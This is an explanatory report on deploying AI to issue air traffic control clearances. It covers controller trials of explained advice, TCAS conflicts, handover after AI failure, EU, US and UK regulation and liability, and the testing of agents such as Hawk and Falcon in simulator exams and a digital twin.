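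For *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed data from 32. Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that handled routine work and proposed a new heading whenever two aircraft were in conflict.

The advice followed the controller's own style, the group's typical style, or an optimised solution based on neither. It came with one of three levels of explanation. The simplest was a line showing the new heading. The second added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, and the third added a text explanation, including how far apart the aircraft would pass. Each controller saw all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios.

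The researchers measured whether controllers accepted or changed the advice, how much they agreed with it, how closely it resembled their own solution, how well they understood it, their workload, their response time, and how much they altered the planned distance between the aircraft.

Explanations had no significant overall effect on any of them. If anything, controllers responded less favourably when they had more explanation. In one Italian scenario, fuller explanations raised agreement with the group's solution but lowered agreement with the personal and optimised ones. Westin and colleagues suggest that the details made it easier for controllers to see when the advice aimed for a different distance than they preferred.

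Personal advice had mixed results. In one Italian scenario, controllers changed the planned distance by an average of 0.54 NM when the advice was optimised and 1.62 NM when it was personal. In one Swedish scenario, they agreed significantly more with personal and group advice than with the optimised solution. The optimised advice aimed for about 7 NM between aircraft in Italy and over 10 NM in Sweden. The personal models were also unreliable, because most controllers did not solve the same conflict the same way each time.

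Controllers might reject an AI's solution even when it matches their own. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, followed up earlier experiments in which controllers sometimes rejected their own previous solutions when they believed these came from automation.

For safety, higher acceptance is the wrong goal. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the European Commission's summary of MAHALO, says that a good explanation should reduce acceptance of poor advice. MAHALO did not insert dangerous advice to test whether explanations helped controllers spot it. The summary also warns that advice can add work, because controllers have to compare it with their own plan, and can steer them towards one kind of solution. MAHALO's advice always moved one aircraft, although some controllers prefer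 to turn both slightly.

A more useful explanation would show the assumption that could make the clearance fail if it were wrong. For the direct climb, the screen could read "safe only if climbing at 1,250 feet a minute or more". The controller can compare that with the aircraft's actual climb rate more easily than they can judge a general account of how the AI reached its decision.

The controls matter as much as the AI's explanation of its advice. In the Italian simulation, controllers could adjust the advice but had no button to reject it, so they couldn't choose to move the other aircraft instead. The Swedish version added a reject button. An AI that sends clearances needs at least three separate controls: one to stop a message, one to take back a flight and one to switch the AI off for the whole sector.

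Later SESAR work has not yet filled the gap. ENAC (2025), the French civil aviation university, announced that from 24 to 28 March 2025 it and Airbus Defence and Space were testing an AI assistant for resolving conflicts, as part of the JARVIS project. The announcement was published a day before the session ended and contains no results. Another project, CODA, has reported improvements in workload, stress and fatigue, but its system predicts the controller's mental state and reallocates tasks. CODA's *Operational services and environment description (OSED)* (2024) assumes that reliable AI assistants will be available.

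### When a clearance competes with TCAS

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were converging at flight level 360 near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working two positions alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated the instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided 43 seconds after the controller's first call, killing all 71 people on board.

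The controller's instruction would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing had stayed level, and TCAS would have separated them if both crews had obeyed it. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

Several other safeguards were missing that night. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines in Zurich, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger on his own equipment couldn't get through. One maintenance job can therefore disable several safeguards that look independent on a diagram, and an AI should not be in use while its backups are out of service.

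Crews now follow TCAS when it contradicts a controller's clearance. Once a crew reports a TCAS order, the controller must not change the aircraft's path until the crew reports it is clear of the conflict. An AI needs the same rule built in, but it may learn of the order too late. Erzberger and Heere note that ground systems can read an aircraft's TCAS status over the radar data link. But an en-route radar antenna takes 12 seconds to complete a rotation, and at Überlingen the controller's instruction and the TCAS order were seven seconds apart.

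Timing is tight even when the backup works as designed. In the head-on example, TSAFE would act one minute before the loss of separation, or 80 seconds before the aircraft would meet. TCAS could order a climb or descent 35 seconds before they would meet. If the message takes 12 seconds to arrive and the crew takes 10 to respond, the manoeuvre has 23 seconds to take effect before that point. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet a minute would move only 575 feet in that time, so TCAS might still intervene. Erzberger and Heere suggest that turns may be less likely to conflict with TCAS, which orders only climbs and descents.

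The AI should lose the ability to send altitude changes to a pair of aircraft in conflict well before TCAS could act. A sensible cut-off is the two-minute point, where Erzberger's design passes the conflict to TSAFE.

### Handing the traffic back

If the AI fails or someone switches it off, the controllers responsible for the sector must take back its flights. The shift supervisor can find extra staff and ask neighbouring sectors to send less traffic, but usually won't know the individual flights well enough to control them.

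For each flight, the controllers need the aircraft's position, its current clearance, the AI's next planned step, any agreement with the next sector, and any message that the crew has not yet answered. An unanswered message is easy to overlook, but a crew might accept a text clearance half a minute after the AI has been switched off and start a climb that the controller doesn't know about.

How quickly controllers must take over depends on how the AI leaves the traffic. If they need ten seconds to review each flight, 12 flights take two minutes and 22 take almost four. Controllers have that time if the AI has always maintained ensured separation. If the jet is levelling off at 330, it needs no immediate action, but if it is climbing straight to 360 and depends on a good climb rate, the controller may not reach it for almost two minutes because it is 12th in the review. Mallard's test of 15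 minutes without instructions would leave plenty of time for the review.

Arrivals close to the runway allow no such delay. An aircraft heading towards the final approach path may need a turn within a minute, and at 180 knots it covers 3 NM in that time. A controller could take over safely only if they were already following the sequence closely, which is another reason to let the AI propose the landing order but not issue the turns.

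Controllers can take flights back one by one when a storm is approaching. A sudden failure is harder to handle, especially if the AI stops working while the display still marks its flights as under control. The AI should send a signal to a separate monitor every few seconds. If the signal stops, the monitor should block unsent clearances, mark every flight as the controller's and sound an alarm. The controller must also be able to start the same handover by hand, because the AI may keep sending the signal while making poor decisions.

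### How much traffic to accept

The safest rule for early use is to limit traffic to what the staff on duty could handle without the AI, because they would still have to manage the aircraft already in the air if the software failed.

Suppose a sector's controllers can handle 15 aircraft unaided, and the AI raises the limit to 22. Each aircraft takes 12 minutes to cross the sector. If the AI fails when the sector is full and neighbouring sectors stop sending traffic immediately, the number falls to 15 after just under four minutes. If the neighbouring sectors need five minutes to stop the flow, the controllers are overloaded for almost nine. At the start, the controllers have 231 pairs of aircraft to keep apart instead of 105, while still working out what the AI was doing.

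That last difficulty means the cap should be below the normal manual limit, perhaps 12 aircraft instead of 15. It should also depend on who is on duty. If a service provider uses the AI to justify a smaller shift, the cap has to fall too. If controllers lose practice, they will be able to handle fewer aircraft without the AI, so the provider needs to remeasure that number from time to time.

The rule reduces capacity. If each aircraft stays 12 minutes, a steady 15 aircraft amounts to 75 flights an hour, while 22 would allow 110. The cap therefore gives up 35 flights an hour, and a cap of 12 would give up 50. Limiting traffic this way also removes one of the main reasons for buying the system. NASA's researchers studied automated separation because they expected more traffic than people could control by hand.

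Supporters of a higher cap could propose a second AI to take over when the first fails, which would help if the two had different weaknesses. In the meantime, an AI under the cap could still save fuel through better climbs and reduce delays through better landing orders. In a simulation by Homola and colleagues, participants rated operations as safe 90.6% of the time at 1.5 times normal traffic but only 67.5% of the time at twice normal traffic, which is another reason for caution.

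The failure of the UK's flight-planning system on 28 August 2023 shows both the value of stopping safely and the weakness of an identical backup. NATS's software received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris in which two points, thousands of miles apart, had the same three-letter name. The software could not work out the part of the route through UK airspace and shut down to avoid giving controllers wrong data. The backup ran the same software, so it shut down when it received the same plan. Both systems were down within about 20 seconds.

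Controllers could still keep aircraft apart because the system had already stored about four hours of flight data. But staff had to enter new flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of several hundred, and NATS restricted traffic before the stored data ran out. Airlines cancelled more than 1,500 flights that day, and the disruption affected over 700,000 passengers.

Those four hours gave NATS time to hold aircraft on the ground. If an AI that issues clearances failed, controllers would have only minutes to respond, and the flights that mattered most would already be in the air.

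## What do the rules require, and who answers for a wrong clearance?

As of December 2026, the EU, the US and the UK have no binding rules written specifically for an AI that issues clearances. All three impose general duties on anyone who changes an air traffic system, and those duties would already apply to such an AI. European regulators are adding AI requirements, most of which are still in draft.

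| Document | Date | Status | Effect on AI for controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation (EU) 2017/373 | 2017 | Binding | Service providers must assess the safety of every change |
| Regulation (EU) 2023/1768 | 2023 | Binding | Ground equipment needs a certificate, declaration or statement of compliance |
| AI Act, Article 108 | In force August 2024 | Binding on the European Commission | Future aviation rules must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account |
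| Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | In force July 2026 | Binding on the European Commission | Extends that duty to more aviation rules |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Proposal | Detailed requirements for AI at Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA's second proposal | Planned for 2026 | Still to come in September 2026 | Would tie those requirements to air traffic rules |
| EASA's concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Draft guidance | Adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 |
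| FAA's AI safety assurance roadmap | 2024 | Plan | Principles only |

### How the AI Act reaches air traffic control

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in many regulated products. Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. The Italian version of the MAHALO trial had no reject button, which would have been hard to reconcile with these requirements.

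However, a service provider does not have to comply with Article 14 directly. The Act lists the EU's civil aviation law among several older laws that have their own approval systems. Only Articles 6(1), 102 to 109 and 112 apply to high-risk AI in products under those laws, according to the text archived by ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks AI legislation.

Article 108 of the AI Act amends the basic aviation law, *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018), by adding nearly the same sentence to six of its articles. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 108* reproduces the wording. When the European Commission adopts detailed rules on AI safety components, it must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which includes Article 14. Two of the six amended articles, 43 and 47, concern air traffic management.

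The duty therefore falls on the Commission. A service provider will have no duty under this route until the Commission, working from EASA's drafts, adds an oversight requirement to the aviation rules. The Commission also has some freedom in shaping that requirement, because "taken into account" is weaker than "complied with", and the Act's recitals call for it to respect each sector's existing authorities and procedures.

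In July 2026 the EU widened the duty by adding the same sentence to seven more articles of the aviation law, including those on controllers' licences and training. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It is stricter about machinery (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The Commission must ensure that new machinery rules reflect the high-risk requirements, and those rules must apply by 2 August 2028, while the aviation amendments set no deadline.

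The aviation amendments in Article 108 also don't mention Section 3 of the Act's third chapter, which sets out the duties of organisations that use an AI system. These include the duty in Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Section 2 covers how developers design and document a system. A control centre's duty to train its supervisors and give them enough time therefore has to come from aviation law.

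### What EASA has proposed

EASA published its first draft requirements, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon were in the group that helped develop it. The draft covers EASA's Levels 1 and 2, which range from tools that only inform the controller to AI that acts while a controller watches.

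120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone-rules website, summarises four of the draft specifications. They would work roughly as follows for an AI that prepares climb clearances for a controller to approve.

The service provider or supplier would first declare the operational domain. It would then classify what could go wrong by severity, from H1 (fatalities) to H5 (no effect), and estimate how often each failure would occur. Severity and frequency determine an assurance level, which sets how much evidence the developer has to produce.

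The data would have to represent the declared domain. If the training flights included few heavy jets on warm days, the AI could predict climbs that those jets can't achieve, the error behind the unsafe climb to flight level 360. EASA told Halldale that organisations would have to keep training and test data traceable and independent of each other.

The human-centred design specification calls for explanations that operators can use, a shared understanding of the situation, and ways to reassign tasks and manage errors. In 120magl's air traffic example, an assistant that suggests how to resolve a conflict has to explain its reasoning clearly and let the controller override it instantly. The controller can do that only before the clearance goes out. Once the crew has accepted it, a correction takes tens of seconds, so a button to veto a clearance before it is sent would meet the override requirement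 more convincingly than a button to take back a delegated flight.

After approval, the organisation would track performance indicators and keep records that investigators could use. The AI could not keep learning in service, so developers would retrain it offline and introduce each new version through a controlled change.

According to 120magl, the draft excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that keep learning while in use, and hybrid AI with a high safety impact. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later.

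That would exclude most of the agents now controlling simulated traffic, including Project Bluebird's reinforcement-learning agent. It would probably also exclude the rule-based Hawk, since AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes the draft as covering data-driven systems. An optimiser like Falcon that relied on a learned forecast of climb rates might count as a hybrid. A sequencing aid that learned from past arrivals and only gave advice would fit the draft much more easily.

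Whether the exclusion for catastrophic failures covers an AI that assigns altitudes probably depends on how assessors treat the other safeguards. A wrong altitude can lead to a catastrophic collision. A service provider could argue that the AI's failure alone would not cause one, because the conflict alert, TCAS and an independent check would also have to fail. That argument is weak where the safeguards share data, such as a wrong altitude reported by a transponder. The AI's eligibility for approval under the draft could therefore depend on whether the safeguards are independent.

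None of this binds anyone yet. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported on 10 September that comments had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses or its second proposal, which is meant to connect the specifications to the rules for air traffic management and other fields. In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller dates this phase of EASA's work to 2024–2027, so the rules were unlikely to be finished in 2026.

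The concept paper is further from law because EASA uses it to develop ideas that may later become rules. EASA cautions that the paper "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance", as quoted in mefby's *EASA AI Concept Paper*. Issue 02, from March 2024, covered machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. EASA released Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules and facts) and Level 3.

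Proposed Issue 03 therefore covers the techniques behind Bluebird's agents and the kind of operation that ARGOS might attempt at night, but only as guidance. In early December, EASA's website still listed the paper as a proposed issue. A service provider could use it to prepare for talks with a regulator, but could not claim that following it satisfied a legal requirement.

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035. This is an outsider's reading of the agency's plans, and the 2025 draft does include Level 2. If he is right, even approval mode is almost a decade away in Europe, and only systems that give advice could enter service sooner.

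### Duties that already apply to any change

Existing rules already apply to AI systems, even without these proposals. Under Regulation 2017/373, a European air traffic service provider must assess the safety of any change to its "functional system", meaning its people, procedures and equipment combined. The assessment must cover the move into service, planned operation in a degraded state, and how the changed parts interact with everything else. For an AI that issues clearances, the degraded state includes reversion, when controllers take back all the traffic.

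The provider must then make a complete, documented argument that its safety criteria are valid, will be met and will continue to be met. It notifies the national authority, which decides whether to review the change. If it does, the provider can't put the change into service without the authority's approval.

These duties apply to how people use the software as well as to the software itself. Moving an arrival tool from advice to approval mode changes the controller's job even if the code stays the same, so the provider needs a new assessment. The provider also needs one after retraining the network, because the clearances may change. If the provider assumes in its argument that controllers will catch 90% of the AI's errors, it has to justify that figure.

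Under Regulation 2023/1768, EASA must certify ground equipment that supports controller–pilot communications, or that supports air traffic control by enabling separation or preventing collisions. Manufacturers can declare the compliance of some other equipment, such as navigation and surveillance systems, and most of the rest needs a statement of compliance. An AI that chooses altitudes would need a certificate, while a flow planning tool like SMART would probably need only a statement of compliance. EASA consulted on updates to the detailed specifications for certificates, declarations and statements of compliance between December 2025 and March 2026.

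But these procedures were developed for conventional equipment. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, point out that traditional hazard assessment assigns assurance levels to a system but does not establish in detail whether the whole operation is safe enough. Methods such as fault trees were first developed to analyze failures of physical parts, but an AI clearance can be dangerous without any such failure if the AI, the controller and the traffic interact badly.

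Stroeve and colleagues propose a seven-step assessment cycle that developers repeat as a design matures. Assessors work through critical scenarios and rate the design as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable in ten areas, including safety, human factors, accountability, responsibility and liability. Developers revise a design that is rated poorly. The paper illustrates the method with the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, an AI tool that helps controllers put aircraft in order. The tool is still in development, so the example shows how an assessment could proceed but can't yet show that the method predicts safety in service.

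In the United States, the FAA approves its own changes to air traffic control. Its Air Traffic Organization runs the service and must assess the risks of a change under the agency's safety management system. A separate FAA office, the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, has to approve certain changes before use, including changes to separation minimums and the measures that control high-risk hazards. No outside body certifies the equipment. Members of Congress asked the FAA for the safety standards behind SMART, which the agency had both introduced and judged ready.

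The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) favours introducing AI in small steps, starting where the risk is low, and distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn in service. It also warns against treating AI as a person, since responsibility belongs to the people who design and use it. The FAA's aircraft certification service published the roadmap, so it is aimed mainly at aircraft and gives no procedure for approving an AI controller. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* still cited the 2024 edition in January 2026. Human-factors guidance on AI in the FAA's own systems followed in 2025, according to the references in *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026). Neither the roadmap nor the guidance has the force of a regulation.

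The UK kept its own versions of Regulations 2017/373 and 2018/1139 when it left the EU, so NATS has much the same duty to assess changes, with the CAA as reviewer. The Air Navigation Order also requires the CAA's approval for air traffic equipment. But the British versions don't include the AI Act's amendments, and ministers amend them separately. For instance, the Department for Transport's draft *Aviation Safety (Amendment) Regulations* (2026) would replace the article on exemptions. The CAA's 2024 strategy for regulating AI is based on government principles that include accountability and a way to contest decisions, but it is policy and creates no British equivalent of Article 14.

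### One loss of separation and four parties

Suppose a European centre uses AI in approval mode. The AI proposes the earlier example's direct climb to flight level 360. The controller looks at it for three seconds and clicks to accept. The jet climbs too slowly and is at the crossing aircraft's altitude just as the two come within 5 NM. The conflict alert goes off, the controller turns the crossing aircraft, and the two pass 3 NM apart with nobody hurt.

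The controller must report the event within 72 hours under Regulation 376/2014, the EU's law on reporting safety incidents. The regulation also protects a "just culture", in which employers do not punish staff for acts or omissions that match their training and experience, although they need not tolerate gross negligence or deliberate violations. The controller sent the clearance, so it would be hard to argue that the AI alone decided. But accepting a plausible proposal in three seconds, during a shift in which hundreds of others had been right, looks much more like an ordinary lapse than gross negligence.

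The service provider chose the AI, decided how many proposals each controller would receive, and argued that the arrangement was safe. The most useful account of its position is a NASA paper, *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 1* (Lacher, Wing and colleagues, 2025), which defines accountability as the obligation to answer for taking or failing to take an action. It argues that an organisation can give a fully automated system the authority and responsibility to act, but that accountability must stay with people, either as individuals or together in an organisation.

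Lacher and colleagues describe aircraft that keep themselves apart using onboard or remote software, so in their scheme accountability moves from pilots and controllers to the companies that operate the aircraft. The nearest equivalent to those companies in a control centre is the service provider. The parallel isn't exact, because here a controller still clicks "accept", which makes it easier for accountability to stay with the controller after much of the decision has moved elsewhere.

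They also distinguish explicit accountability, which is recorded in a law, policy or contract, from implicit accountability, which people infer from training and custom. A developer is implicitly accountable to the organisation that uses its product. If a regulator certifies the product, the developer also becomes explicitly accountable to the regulator. The supplier of an AI that needs an EASA certificate would therefore be accountable in both ways.

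The supplier could also face claims for damages, though not over this incident, since nobody suffered any harm or loss. If the crossing aircraft had manoeuvred sharply and thrown a flight attendant against the ceiling, the EU's new Product Liability Directive might apply. It counts software, including AI, as a product, and is due to cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Innaxis, a research institute in the SafeTeam project, expected the probabilistic predictions of digital assistants to lead to new liability models. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but abandoned it in 2025.

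The regulator has to answer for what it approved. If the national authority accepted an assumption about how many of the AI's errors controllers would catch, without asking for evidence, its review failed too. Getting compensation from a regulator may be harder. In the US, people can sue the federal government over a controller's negligence, but the law exempts decisions that involve policy judgement. The Supreme Court applied that exemption to the FAA's certification of aircraft in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984). A claimant in the US might therefore find it easier to sue over the controller's acceptance of a wrong clearance than over the FAA's decision to introduce the AI.

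Who is most responsible for a wrong clearance depends on why it wasn't caught. The table changes one fact at a time. Its allocations of responsibility follow from the duties above, but no court has tested them.

| What investigators find | Who has most to answer for |
|---|---|
| The screen said "safe only if climbing at 1,250 feet a minute or more", and the controller had time to watch the climb but didn't | The controller, within the limits of just culture |
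| Proposals were arriving every ten seconds | The service provider, which set the workload |
| The supplier had trained the climb forecast on almost no heavy jets | The supplier, and the provider if it never checked the data |
| The provider had switched off the independent check for maintenance and left the AI running | The service provider |
| The safety argument assumed a 90% catch rate that nobody had measured | The provider, and the authority that approved the change |

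Investigators can tell these cases apart only if the records survive. Lacher and colleagues observe that people in aviation tolerate some vagueness about implicit accountability because they trust investigations to find out what went wrong with human decisions. But a controller can explain only why the AI's proposal looked acceptable, not why the AI made it. The provider would therefore need to keep the AI's inputs, its climb forecast, the software version, the result of the independent check, and exactly what the controller's screen showed.

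### Blame without control

Critics of human oversight object that the supervisor can be blamed for the errors of a machine that nobody could have supervised. Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and Elish argued that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

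In an example from road traffic, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company in 2019. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. US accident investigators had blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber for its poor safety culture and for failing to guard against that kind of complacency.

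A controller in approval mode could be in a similar position without looking at a phone. If proposals come faster than anyone can check them, the controller has to skim some. The service provider gains the extra capacity, but the controller is recorded as having approved every clearance.

Controllers already answer for some work they didn't do themselves, since an instructor sitting beside a trainee is responsible for what the trainee transmits. But the instructor can ask what the trainee is planning, has watched the trainee's weaknesses develop over weeks, and can take over to slow things down. A supervisor of an AI may have none of these advantages.

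The controllers in de Rooij's first experiment paid less attention to delegated flights even though they knew they were responsible for them. This is evidence against the argument, made by some, that people stay alert because they will have to answer for the result, though that argument may be partly right.

Just culture is a better reply, but it restrains employers and does not generally prevent prosecutors from bringing criminal charges under national law. Prosecutors can charge managers as well as front-line staff. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees, including managers, of Skyguide, the service provider in the Überlingen collision. The standard of conduct "matching training and experience" is also hard to apply when nobody yet has much experience supervising an AI in live traffic.

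The strongest answer is to write down the organisation's accountability before the system goes live. This builds on Lacher and colleagues, who say that any new way of operating needs explicit accountability to the regulator and a measurable standard for what the operator has to achieve. For AI clearances, the provider could accept accountability in advance for every kind of error that its controllers can't reliably catch, and use simulator results to identify those errors.

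Safety investigators already have a suitable method, the substitution test, in which they judge whether another person with the same training would probably have done the same thing. Seeded errors can show how many controllers would. If half of a centre's controllers miss the slow climb in a simulator, one who misses it in live traffic has performed no worse than many colleagues, and the fault lies mainly in the oversight arrangement. If 19 out of 20 catch it, investigators have more reason to examine why a controller missed it in live traffic, though fatigue or an overloaded sector may still explain it.

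A provider's written promise can't protect a controller from criminal law, and it won't help much if the provider's contract with the supplier contradicts it. But writing the promise would make the provider state what it is asking its controllers to do. The European Cockpit Association wants humans to keep both sole authority to decide and ultimate responsibility. These demands are compatible in advice mode. In veto mode and on delegated flights, the AI has taken over part of the authority, so the case for holding the individual controller responsible for the whole result is weaker. EASA has not resolved this for the most automated systems. The questions it suggested to other aviation authorities in September 2026 still included who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation.

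## How can the AI be tested before it controls live traffic?

A service provider has to argue that its AI is safe before the AI controls any real aircraft, so the evidence must come from tests in which mistakes can't hurt anyone. The three main kinds of test get progressively closer to real operations. The AI first takes simulator exercises written for trainee controllers. It then handles recorded traffic in a digital twin. Finally, in a shadow trial, it receives live traffic data, but its clearances go only to simulated aircraft.

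| Test | Traffic | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator exam | Exercises that instructors wrote | Whether the AI uses safe, recognised technique | How it copes with a real sector |
| Digital twin | Recorded flights, simulated once the AI takes over | How it copes with many days of real traffic patterns | Any danger that the twin models wrongly |
| Shadow trial | Live flights, simulated once the AI takes over | Whether it copes with late, missing or noisy data | What its clearances would have done to real aircraft |

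### An exam written for trainee controllers

The most informative published test so far is Machine Basic Training, which researchers from NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute adapted from the five-month course that NATS trainees take first. Trainees study law, weather, aircraft performance and radio procedure, and work through about 30 simulator exercises while staff act as the pilots. The exercises take place in Medway, a fictional sector that combines typical en-route problems. The course follows legal requirements that the CAA oversees.

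Carvell and colleagues held 15 workshops with working controllers and instructors to decide which parts of the course a machine could take. They began with the 39 objectives that instructors assess in practical exercises. The course sorts these into six competencies, and the machine version grades four of them:

- Safety: maintaining both the separation minimum and ensured separation.
- Controlling: using headings, climbs and descents effectively.
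- Planning: foreseeing conflicts and preparing for them early.
- Coordination: delivering each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed place and level.

The other two, communication and human factors (such as a trainee's resilience after a mistake), are out of scope. Some skills within the four graded areas are also excluded. An agent doesn't have to know which cruising levels are for eastbound flights and which are for westbound. It doesn't negotiate with neighbouring sectors, because the exercise fixes the agreements in advance. Developers can turn the wind off. The agent also doesn't have to verify the altitude that an arriving aircraft reports, although this check is one of the few ways to discover that a transponder is wrong by 1,000 feet.

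The agent also sends its clearances as data, and the simulator accepts several at once, whereas a voice frequency carries only one at a time. If an agent issued six clearances together and each took ten seconds to speak and read back, the sixth crew would start to hear theirs 50 seconds late. At 480 knots, their aircraft would have flown almost 7 NM by then. A plan that passes the exam could therefore fail when its clearances are spoken over the radio, even if every clearance is correct.

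An agent can practise on the training exercises as often as its developers like, but the exam exercises stay hidden, as they do for human trainees. In the exam, the agent controls traffic in three 30-minute exercises while an instructor watches. The instructor marks each of four competencies on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved" and writes down the reasons. A certified assessor then reads all the reports and grades each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The agent passes only if all four are satisfactory.

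### How far instructors agree

An exam that relies on judgement is useful only if different instructors judge the same performance similarly. Carvell and colleagues checked this with 19 recorded runs of about 30 minutes each, some by human trainees and some by agents. At least seven instructors marked each run independently.

The average Spearman correlation between pairs of instructors was 0.59, where 1 means they ranked the runs identically and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64. Randomly shuffling each run's scores produced far lower agreement on both measures, so chance doesn't explain the result. Instructors were also about as consistent when marking agents as when marking trainees.

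The two figures are less independent than they look. For *m* instructors who all rank the same runs without ties,

average Spearman correlation = (m × W − 1) / (m − 1)

With seven instructors and a W of 0.64, this gives 0.58, almost exactly the other result, so both indicate moderate agreement. By the standard formula for averaging raters, the average mark from seven instructors would correlate at about 0.91 with the average from another seven. One instructor's mark for one run is much less dependable. A single mark is acceptable for showing developers what to fix, but a decision to let an agent near live traffic should be based on marks from several instructors per run.

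### Why Hawk failed without losing separation

The researchers tested two agents in January 2025, the rule-based Hawk and the optimiser Falcon, and retested Hawk in August after revising its rules.

| Graded satisfactory? | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

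Falcon did well on coordination because its designers required every plan to meet the agreed exit levels. Hawk missed exit levels three times in January, once badly enough to involve two other sectors. By August it was finding conflicts earlier and positioning aircraft in advance, and every aircraft left at its agreed level. This was real progress on the exam, but new exercises would have been a stricter test. The paper describes only three, so Hawk seems to have faced the same ones again after its developers had read detailed reports on its first attempt.

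Hawk's most instructive failure was on safety. The assessor found that Hawk had kept the aircraft separated throughout, but noted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. Hawk gave the unsafe clearance first and added headings afterwards to make it safe, so for a time safety depended on a later message getting through. The seven faults occurred over 90 minutes of control, or about one every 13 minutes.

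An instructor would object to the direct climb to flight level 360 even though the simulator recorded no loss of separation, because that outcome depended on the jet happening to climb fast enough. If each of six such clearances has a 5% chance of meeting a slow climb, the chance that all six turn out well is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so a bad method would probably still produce a clean record.

The college simulator doesn't offer even that 26% chance of exposure. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) explain in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* that the simulator's exercises leave out the uncertainty in how real aircraft perform. A risky climb that works there once will work every time, so only an instructor's judgement will catch it. The digital twin's developers have since tried to automate part of this judgement with a measure that projects aircraft paths forward with wide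 margins for uncertainty and checks whether the aircraft would stay apart without further instructions.

Computing speed also affected the results. Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, told the air navigation trade body CANSO that the team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with the exam (CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*). The agent then struggled with long-term planning and failed. Cannon blamed processing power rather than the agent's logic. That distinction is useful to a developer but makes little difference to a service provider, because an agent must also keep up with live traffic.

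A reinforcement-learning agent may have taken the same exam since. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study on a website for building assurance arguments, reports that such an agent completed Machine Basic Training. But the paper it cites tested only Hawk and Falcon, and without published grades the claim is too weak to count as a result. The case study also describes a hypothetical future trial in which the agent has already passed, and later raises the question of whether a reinforcement-learning agent should be assessed in this way at all. Carvell and colleagues planned to test further agents, including Mallard, once they were mature.

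Passing would be only an entry-level qualification. A human trainee who completes the Basic course still needs advanced training, and must then qualify on real sectors under supervision before working alone.

### Checking the digital twin against recorded flights

Testing the AI on recorded traffic requires a simulator that behaves like the real sector. Project Bluebird's digital twin covers the high-altitude airspace of the London Area Control Centre and draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. The user picks one or more sectors for the AI to control, and aircraft everywhere else follow their recorded paths. When a flight enters the AI's sector, the twin stops replaying its recorded path and simulates how the aircraft responds to the AI's clearances.

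In early trials of this kind, an agent controlled past traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers handled the sector above. Karp and Iannotta report in the magazine Aerospace America that the Turing Institute called the results "promising", but their article includes no figures. The controllers also pointed out unrealistic details in the twin, such as aircraft entering the sector where they never would have in reality.

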